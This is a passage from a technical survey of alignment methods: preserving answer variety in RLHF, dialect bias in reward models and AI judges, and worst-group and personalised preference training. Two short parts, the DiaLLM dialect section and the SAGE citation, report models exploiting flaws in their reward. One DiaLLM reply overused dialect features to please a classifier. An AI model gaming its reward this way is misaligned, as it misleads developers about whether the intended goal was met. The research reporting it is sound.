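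The researchers tested this on hard planning and routing problems, where finding any valid solution is much easier than finding a good one. Solution quality, measured against near-optimal solutions, rose from 40.1% with GRPO to 43.9%. When the problems were presented as images, it rose from 38.4% to 43.1%. Scores also improved by 2.0% in mathematics and by 2.3% on unrelated tasks. These results suggest the model explored more during training, but they don't measure how many different answers a user would see.

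Averaging log-probabilities over tokens prevents long answers from looking artificially unlikely, but it also hides large differences in the probabilities of whole answers. Suppose two correct answers have 100 tokens each, with average log-probabilities of −0.5 and −0.6. Their shares $q_i$ are nearly even, at 52.5% and 47.5%, but the first answer is about 22,000 times as likely as the second. A policy can therefore nearly satisfy the new term and still almost never give the second answer.

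### Keeping the range of topics from pretraining

SFT can also narrow a model, and Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, address that stage. They separate what an answer is about from how the model writes it. If $z$ is a short description of the content, their target is

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_z R(z\mid x)\,Q^*(y\mid x,z).$$

$R$ is the range of content the model learned in pretraining, and $Q^*$ is the way of answering it learns in post-training.

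To train toward this target, the method puts a description before each pretraining document, listing details such as its topic, its type and the people in it. The SFT examples have descriptions too, but the loss excludes those descriptions, so the model learns to write the answers without learning to copy the examples' narrow choice of topics. When someone uses the model, it first writes a description and then an answer to match.

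Researchers asked models for stories and measured how much features such as setting and genre varied. In both the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, larger base models told more varied stories than smaller ones, while larger instruction-tuned models generally told less varied ones. Models trained on more supervised fine-tuning (SFT) examples also told less varied stories. With annotations, a model of 2.5 billion parameters closed about 85% of the gap in variety between the ordinary tuned model and the base model. At best, variety fell by only a sixth as much as it did with standard SFT.

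Developers have to annotate the pretraining data first, so they can't simply apply the method to a finished model. Leaving descriptions out of the loss doesn't freeze the weights that produce them, so training on the answers could still indirectly change the descriptions. Springer and colleagues studied SFT, so it is unknown whether the benefit would survive later reinforcement learning.

### Why researchers disagree about the type of KL

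GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the type of KL matters less for coverage than β, the rewards and the reference probabilities. Li, Zhou and colleagues call the choice of divergence "a neglected key", and Li, Li and colleagues attribute mode collapse to reverse KL. Much of the disagreement arises because the three groups use forward KL in different ways.

The SQL results don't contradict the theory of GX-Chen and colleagues, who analyse a forward-KL penalty added to a reward on the same prompt. In the SQL experiments, the mastered prompts have no reward term, so the forward KL on those prompts has a fixed target, which is the reference model's correct answers. GX-Chen and colleagues treat that case separately.

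With no reward on a prompt, forward and reverse KL have the same optimum, the reference model. They can still behave differently in training because forward KL is estimated from stored answers and reverse KL from the model's new samples. If one SQL style has dropped to one answer in a thousand, eight new samples will include it less than 1% of the time, so a penalty estimated from them will rarely help restore it directly. The stored answers still contain the style at its original rate. The SQL comparison changed the reward as well as the divergence, since the new method stopped rewarding the model on mastered prompts and the reverse-KL baseline didn't. Applying reverse KL without reward to the same mastered prompts would be a fairer test.

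The theory of GX-Chen and colleagues also assumes that the model can reach the ideal policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers the case where it can't. Suppose the best varied policy within reach is right 99% of the time and has a KL divergence of 0.7 from the reference model, while a narrow policy is right 99.9% of the time and has a divergence of 5. Reward minus the penalty is 0.99 − 0.7β for the first and 0.999 − 5β for the second, so the narrow policy scores higher whenever β is below about 0.002. A small β can therefore cause collapse even when the ideal policy is varied, because a tiny gain in accuracy outweighs the penalty for losing variety.

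The batch-matching method fits the theory of GX-Chen and colleagues better than the explanation published with it does. Li, Li and colleagues show that, without an entropy bonus, the target of ordinary training shrinks to the highest-scoring answer. Minimising forward KL toward that target would therefore also produce collapse. Their method changes the target and uses squared error instead of KL.

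The type of KL still has some effect. In the chat experiment, MARA did better on both reward and distinct ideas with a forward-KL penalty than with a reverse-KL one. But *SAGE* (2026) warns that weakening or replacing the usual penalty often destabilises training. The model may then learn to exploit flaws in the reward, or become less accurate when it gets only one try.

### What more variety can't do

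These methods mostly redistribute probability among answers to the same prompt, so they don't teach a model to interpret a dialect. If a model misinterprets a maths problem written in African American English (AAE), training it to use a wider range of correct methods on the standard English version doesn't help. It needs training that makes the right answer more likely on the AAE version.

Random variation also doesn't give each user the answer that suits them. Among the hundred headache sufferers, matching the vote satisfies fewer people than always recommending a painkiller, and MARA's even split satisfies only 50. Variety is more useful when people can compare several answers. If an app shows four replies, at least one recommends rest 94% of the time under an even split and 76% under a 70–30 split. After standard RLHF at β = 0.1, from an evenly split reference model, at least one recommends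 rest less than 0.1% of the time.

The man on warfarin may not benefit even from four replies, because he has to know which one is safe for him.

### Who chooses the target

Each method builds in a different idea of a fair share. Suppose the reference model recommends a painkiller 90% of the time and rest 10%, while users prefer the painkiller 70–30. If each method reached its target exactly, answer B would get the following share:

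| Target | Share of replies recommending rest |
| --- | --- |
| Standard RLHF at β = 0.1 | 0.002% |
| MARA, if rest scores above the threshold | 50% |
| MARA at β = 0.1, if rest scores below the threshold | 0.002% |
| Preference matching | 30% |
| Stance-distribution matching | whatever the developer chooses |
| Inverse probability scaling | 0 to nearly 50%, depending on where the reward scale starts |
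| Forward KL to the reference model, with no reward | 10% |

None of these shares is right for every question. An even split may suit a choice between two reasonable remedies, but it would greatly exaggerate a view that one person in a hundred holds. Questions of fact, such as whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, don't need a split. For political controversies, the representative panel that Coyne recommends could set the target, though it would first have to agree on which viewpoints to count.

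Dierking and colleagues do not say how developers should choose targets. Their method also protects only the values that someone thinks to list. In both their runs, the model's default on the value without a target became more one-sided, much as it does in ordinary training.

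## Measuring and improving results for small groups

A developer has to know that a model serves a group badly before trying to fix it, and an ordinary test often can't show this. Suppose a group makes up 1% of users and the developer tests the model on 10,000 randomly chosen prompts. About 100 of them come from the group. If the model answers 80% of those correctly, the standard error of its score is

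$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{100}}=0.04,$$

or four percentage points. A three-point gap, which is about what GPT-5.5 shows on problems written in AAE, would disappear in the noise.

### Finding a gap

The developer needs about 1,400 prompts from the group to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point gap at the usual 5% significance level. A random sample would need about 140,000 prompts to include that many, so it makes more sense to oversample the group by deliberately collecting 1,400 prompts from it. When calculating the overall average, the developer then has to weight each group by its real share of users. *MixDPO* (2026) reports that the most frequent comparisons dominate averages on preference datasets, which can hide differences between subgroups.

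Matched pairs, which put the same question in two forms, need even fewer prompts. Suppose a model gets both versions right in 74% of pairs, only the standard English version in 6%, only the AAE version in 3%, and neither in 17%. The gap is again three points, but the noise comes only from the 9% of pairs where the results differ, so about 780 pairs are enough to detect it. Pairs also rule out the possibility that one group asked harder questions.

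Testing many groups can produce false alarms. If a model's true accuracy is 80% for each of 100 groups, and the developer tests 100 prompts from each, the lowest group score will typically be about 70% by chance. Testing new prompts from that group would show whether the gap is real.

To find out which training stage produced a gap, developers can run the same test on the checkpoints saved before and after each stage. *DiaLLM* has the data for this comparison. It gave three open models further pretraining on 18 varieties of English, then SFT, then preference training. It tested each stage on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, and on VALUE, which rewrites GLUE's texts in AAE. The table shows the GLUE score minus the VALUE score, in percentage points.

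| Model | At the start | After further pretraining | After SFT | After DPO | After GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.7 | 7.8 | 5.5 | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 10.0 | 8.3 | 7.1 | 5.9 | 7.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.3 | 8.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 | −2.3 |

The gaps narrowed, but Llama's did so mostly because its standard English score fell, from 52.9% to 49.3% by the end of SFT. Its AAE score rose only from 43.2% to 43.8%. Qwen's negative gap suggests that the two scores aren't strictly comparable, since there is no obvious reason for it to understand AAE better than standard English.

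### Artificial dialect and biased judges

VALUE produces its AAE texts by rule, which takes little work but is unreliable. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites studies in which artificial AAE made the effects of dialect look smaller than they are. Artificial AAE can also make them look larger. The reward models that Mire and colleagues tested penalised rule-converted AAE more consistently than human-written AAE. Texts from real speakers are safer, but someone still has to check that the AAE and standard English versions mean the same thing.

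Using a language model to mark answers can introduce the same prejudice the test is meant to detect. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked three models to score 2,019 tweets in African American English (AAE) and human-written standard English versions of them. The models scored each text from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness, and all three rated the AAE versions less favourably on average.

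The difference between dialects grew when a model saw both versions together. The average effect size rose by 52% in DeepSeek-V3, though the side-by-side effect was weaker in some Llama models. Naming the dialects in these comparisons increased the difference further in DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model. AI judges often compare two answers side by side, so this is a reason to distrust them when the answers differ in dialect.

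Kondapally and colleagues also measured the average size of the difference within each pair, ignoring its direction:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|s_i^{\text{standard}}-s_i^{\text{AAE}}\big|.$$

Measuring how much ratings change within each pair, regardless of direction, detects effects of dialect that an ordinary average can miss. If a model rates the African American English version one point higher in half the pairs and one point lower in the other half, the average difference is zero, even though changing the dialect changed every rating. Random variation also increases this measure, so developers need to know how much the ratings vary when the model rates the same text repeatedly.

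AI judges can also be poor at judging dialect. *DiaLLM* asked people whether a dialect-trained model's reply or an ordinary assistant's reply sounded more like Northern British English. Leaving out ties, people chose the dialect-trained model 87% of the time. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, chose it only 32% of the time, or 60% when given a list of the dialect's features. The gap is large, although the human figure comes from just two annotators and 25 pairs of replies.

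### Training for the worst-served group

Standard training maximises the average reward over all users. Worst-group training instead maximises the reward of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_g\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_g,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_g(x,y)\big].$$

$D_g$ is the distribution of prompts from group $g$, and $r_g$ is that group's reward. RLHF versions also subtract the usual KL penalty.

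Suppose 90% of users belong to one group and 10% to another. Policy A gives them average rewards of 0.9 and 0.3, and policy B gives them 0.82 and 0.7. The overall average is 0.84 for A and 0.808 for B, so standard training selects A. Worst-group training selects B whatever the groups' sizes, because B's lowest group average is 0.7 and A's is 0.3. Standard training would select B only if the small group made up more than a sixth of users.

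Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, used this rule to train image and text classifiers. Their method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), gives each group a weight. At each step, the program multiplies a group's weight by *e* raised to the power of the group's loss times a step size, then rescales the weights to sum to one. If two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2 and 1.2, a step size of 0.5 raises the second group's weight to 62%. Groups that keep doing badly therefore gain influence over the model.

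On the photos labelled by hair colour, group DRO at first gave 41.1% accuracy for the worst-served group, the same as standard training. The network had memorised almost every training photo, which brought its training loss close to zero for all groups, so the group weights had almost no difference to correct. Group DRO worked once the researchers prevented memorisation, either by stopping training early or by penalising large network parameters. The table gives overall accuracy, then accuracy for the worst-served group, in percent.

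| Task | Standard training | Sampling all groups equally | Group DRO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bird photos | 97.0 / 63.7 | 95.1 / 88.0 | 93.5 / 91.4 |
| Hair colour | 94.9 / 47.8 | 92.9 / 83.3 | 92.9 / 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 82.8 / 66.4 | 81.2 / 64.8 | 81.4 / 77.7 |

Equal sampling, a simpler remedy, did nearly as well on photos but slightly worsened results for the worst-served group on MultiNLI. It corrects for a group's small size but not for how hard the group's cases are.

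### Worst-group training for language models

In 2024, Chakraborty and colleagues applied the worst-group rule to RLHF in a method called MaxMin-RLHF. It finds the groups without labels by assigning each annotator to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices, retraining each reward model on its own annotators, and repeating. In a test with two groups of annotators simulated by GPT-4, it sorted every annotator correctly after four rounds. Once the groups are sorted, MaxMin-RLHF trains the policy at each step on the reward of the group that is currently worst off.

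In three tests, policies trained with MaxMin-RLHF beat the original model in 54.5% to 60% of comparisons, whichever group's tastes GPT-4 used to judge them. Policies trained with a single reward, learned from a 10-to-1 mix of annotators, won only 45% to 46% of comparisons judged by the minority's tastes. This comparison favors MaxMin-RLHF, which apparently learned from equal numbers of annotators in each group. When the single reward was trained on an even mix, MaxMin-RLHF's advantage for the same group was only two to eight percentage points, in tests with 50 prompts each. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) also found smaller gaps in a controlled experiment when a separate reward was learned for each group.

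*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) adapts DPO and IPO, a related method that is less prone to pushing probabilities to extremes, to give more weight to groups whose preferences the model predicts badly. The prompt includes the user's group, so the model can learn a different answer for each group. The paper abbreviates its method as GRPO, but it is unrelated to the reinforcement learning algorithm of the same name.

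Ramesh and colleagues tested the IPO version of their method on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using the small model Gemma-2B. The method predicted preferences in the worst-served country better than ordinary IPO did, and the countries' losses became more equal. The two worst-served countries were already behind before preference training, so the method was reducing an existing gap. It also treated each country's most popular answer as the right one, so it doesn't help people who disagree with most of their compatriots. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their method has little advantage when groups are similar in size and difficulty.

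It is hard to tell which group is worst off because Bradley–Terry rewards have no natural zero. Adding 1 to all of one group's rewards can change which group has the lowest score without changing any predicted votes. Ramesh and colleagues avoid this problem by using prediction loss instead. But if a group's members split evenly on every question, no model can predict their choices better than chance, so their loss stays high under any policy and training keeps increasing their weight.

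### When the group supplies little data

A separate reward model for each group works badly if the group has provided few comparisons. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) studied this by varying the minority's share of the data from 1% to 20%. Its method learns a set of shared features from everyone's comparisons, then gives each group its own weights on those features. With 10,000 comparisons in total, a group with a 1% share has only 100 for training its own reward model, but all 10,000 help to learn the shared features.

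They compared this with MaxMin-RLHF on two tasks. In the first, a small model wrote film reviews. The majority wanted short reviews, while the minority cared mostly about a positive tone and somewhat about length. In the second, a model solved GSM8K problems. The majority mainly wanted short answers, and the minority mainly wanted guiding questions. The table shows the minority's average score. A policy trained on the true rewards scored 0.81 on reviews and 0.41 on maths.

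| Minority's share | Reviews, MaxMin-RLHF | Reviews, SharedRep-RLHF | Maths, MaxMin-RLHF | Maths, SharedRep-RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing features helped most when the minority was small. On maths, MaxMin-RLHF did better once the minority reached 15%. But its maths score was lower with a 5% minority than with a 1% minority, which suggests that results vary a lot between training runs.

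The experimental setup also favoured sharing data, because the simulated groups had a preference in common. A group with unusual tastes would gain less from other people's data, and its own weights still depend on its own comparisons, however many the majority provides.

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) borrows data differently, using the scores of general-purpose reward models to help train reward models for particular countries. Borrowing could do harm where some of a country's preferences disagree with those scores.

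### Learning each user's preferences

Personalisation goes further and adapts the answer to the individual. In Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, researchers at Apple describe a version of GRPO for this purpose. The prompt includes information about the user, and the program sorts users into clusters. Where ordinary GRPO compares an answer only with others to the same prompt, the new version compares its reward with all those that the user's cluster has received so far:

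$$A=\frac{r-\mu_c}{\sigma_c},$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the mean and standard deviation of the cluster's past rewards. When asked to pick a user's next film from four options, a Qwen3-8B model trained this way was right 65.8% of the time, compared with 63.8% for ordinary GRPO.

Wang and colleagues argue that ordinary GRPO favours the majority because it mixes users whose rewards have different typical levels. But by their own description, GRPO only compares answers sampled for the same user, so those differences should already cancel. The new version's gain may come partly from still learning from prompts where the sampled answers are all right or all wrong, which teach ordinary GRPO nothing. That can't be the whole explanation, because training went better with ten clusters than with one. Overall accuracy doesn't show whether small clusters benefited.

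Other methods infer preferences from a user's past choices. Variational preference learning, which Poddar and colleagues proposed in 2024, summarises those choices as a hidden variable, so users don't need group labels. It can't help much with somebody who has only just arrived, which researchers call the cold-start problem, and the problem is worse for small groups. Suppose there are two types of user, and each person picks the answer typical of their type 90% of the time. A new user makes one, two or three choices typical of the minority. The chance that this person really belongs to it is:

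| Minority's share of users | After one choice | After two | After three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 79% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 1% | 8% | 45% | 88% |

The system is therefore likely to keep treating members of the 1% group as part of the majority for longer. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) applies meta-learning to personalised reward models. Meta-learning trains a model on many small tasks so that it can adapt to a new one from a few examples. This speeds up learning, but someone with rare preferences will still need to give more evidence than someone with common ones.

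A man's past choices wouldn't reveal that he takes warfarin. If he mentions it once and the assistant remembers, he is protected in every later conversation, but the company now holds information about his health. It is more troubling if the system guesses facts about him, because he may not know it has done so. *DiaLLM* warns that people could misuse dialect-sensitive models to infer where users come from or their demographic group.

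Labeling a user's group, for example with a profile note saying "speaks AAE", could also lead to worse treatment, because naming the dialect increased the bias in some of the tests by Kondapally and colleagues. Letting users choose when a model uses AAE avoids some of these problems. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites a 2025 study by Sandoval and colleagues in which Black users wanted to make that choice themselves.

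### Remedies for dialect

*DiaLLM* tried to teach models to write in Australian, Indian and Northern British English. After further pretraining, it used software to convert example answers into each dialect and trained the models on them with SFT. It then added DPO, GRPO or GSPO, a variant of GRPO that weights whole answers instead of single tokens. For GRPO and GSPO, most of the reward came from a classifier that detects dialect features.

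The preference methods added little consistent improvement over SFT. On Indian English, Qwen's GLUE score was 62.7% after SFT and between 62.5% and 63.0% after each of the three methods. DPO sometimes lowered scores, and Qwen's VALUE score fell from 55.9% to 50.0% in the Australian version. SFT had more effect on how the models wrote. People judged the SFT version of Llama more dialectal than the ordinary assistant 84% of the time for Indian English and 87% for Northern British English, but only 48% for Australian English.

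GRPO raised the classifier's score the most, but people saw no consistent improvement over SFT. When they compared the three preference methods directly, they judged GRPO the least dialectal in all three varieties. The classifier rewards features that linguists have recorded in a dialect, but using more of them doesn't make a text sound natural. One Northern British reply, for example, recommended decisions that "align with me core values". Strong optimisation exploited a flawed reward, even though the developers designed that reward to help dialect speakers.

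Correcting prejudice against dialect speakers requires comparing prompts, which ordinary preference training doesn't do. Kondapally and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to give tweets in African American English the same scores it had given the matching standard English tweets.

Training on scores reduced the average difference for about half the traits when the model rated tweets separately, but increased it for others. The improvements were less reliable when the model saw both versions of a tweet side by side. Telling the model to be fair sometimes worked better, but the results depended on the wording. Kondapally and colleagues caution that training on scores may equalize the scores without removing the underlying association. They also didn't test whether it changes the advice a model gives to speakers of African American English (AAE).

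### Groups nobody has labelled

Most worst-group methods need group labels, at least during training, and developers often don't have them. Combinations of traits make the problem worse, since ten yes-or-no traits define 1,024 groups, and a test of 10,000 prompts would include about ten from each on average.

Clustering can find some of these groups, as MaxMin-RLHF did with its simulated annotators. Real preferences overlap more, and a method that divides people into two or ten clusters will tend to put a very small group in with a larger one. It would also miss people whose data looks like everyone else's.

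Another approach is to train the model to perform well under any plausible change in the mix of users, without specifying groups. Sagawa and colleagues warn that this can make training too pessimistic, because it accounts for mixtures that would never occur. Their additional experiments suggest that group DRO can still work when group labels are imperfect.

### What the majority gives up

In experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, group DRO lowered overall accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points and raised the worst-served group's accuracy by 11 to 41 points. Most people would probably accept that trade-off, but the worst-group rule can also favor a much worse one. Suppose a third policy, C, gives both groups 0.71. The rule ranks C above B, although the small group gains only 0.01 and the large group loses 0.11.

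Ramesh and colleagues suggest a compromise between average and worst-group performance. One simple version maximises

$$(1-\lambda)\times\text{average reward}+\lambda\times\text{worst group's reward}.$$

In this example, any λ between about 0.08 and 0.90 selects B. The range is wide because B is a sensible choice by either standard. In harder cases the result would depend much more on λ, and Ramesh and colleagues leave open how to set it.

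The majority's loss also depends on which answers are available. Suppose the only two answers for the hundred headache sufferers are a painkiller and rest. Under the worst-group rule, the model gives each answer half the time, which lowers average satisfaction from 0.7 to 0.5. If the model can also give the compromise reply that everyone values at 0.8, it gives that reply every time under the same rule. The seventy then get 0.8 instead of 1, and the thirty get 0.8 instead of 0.
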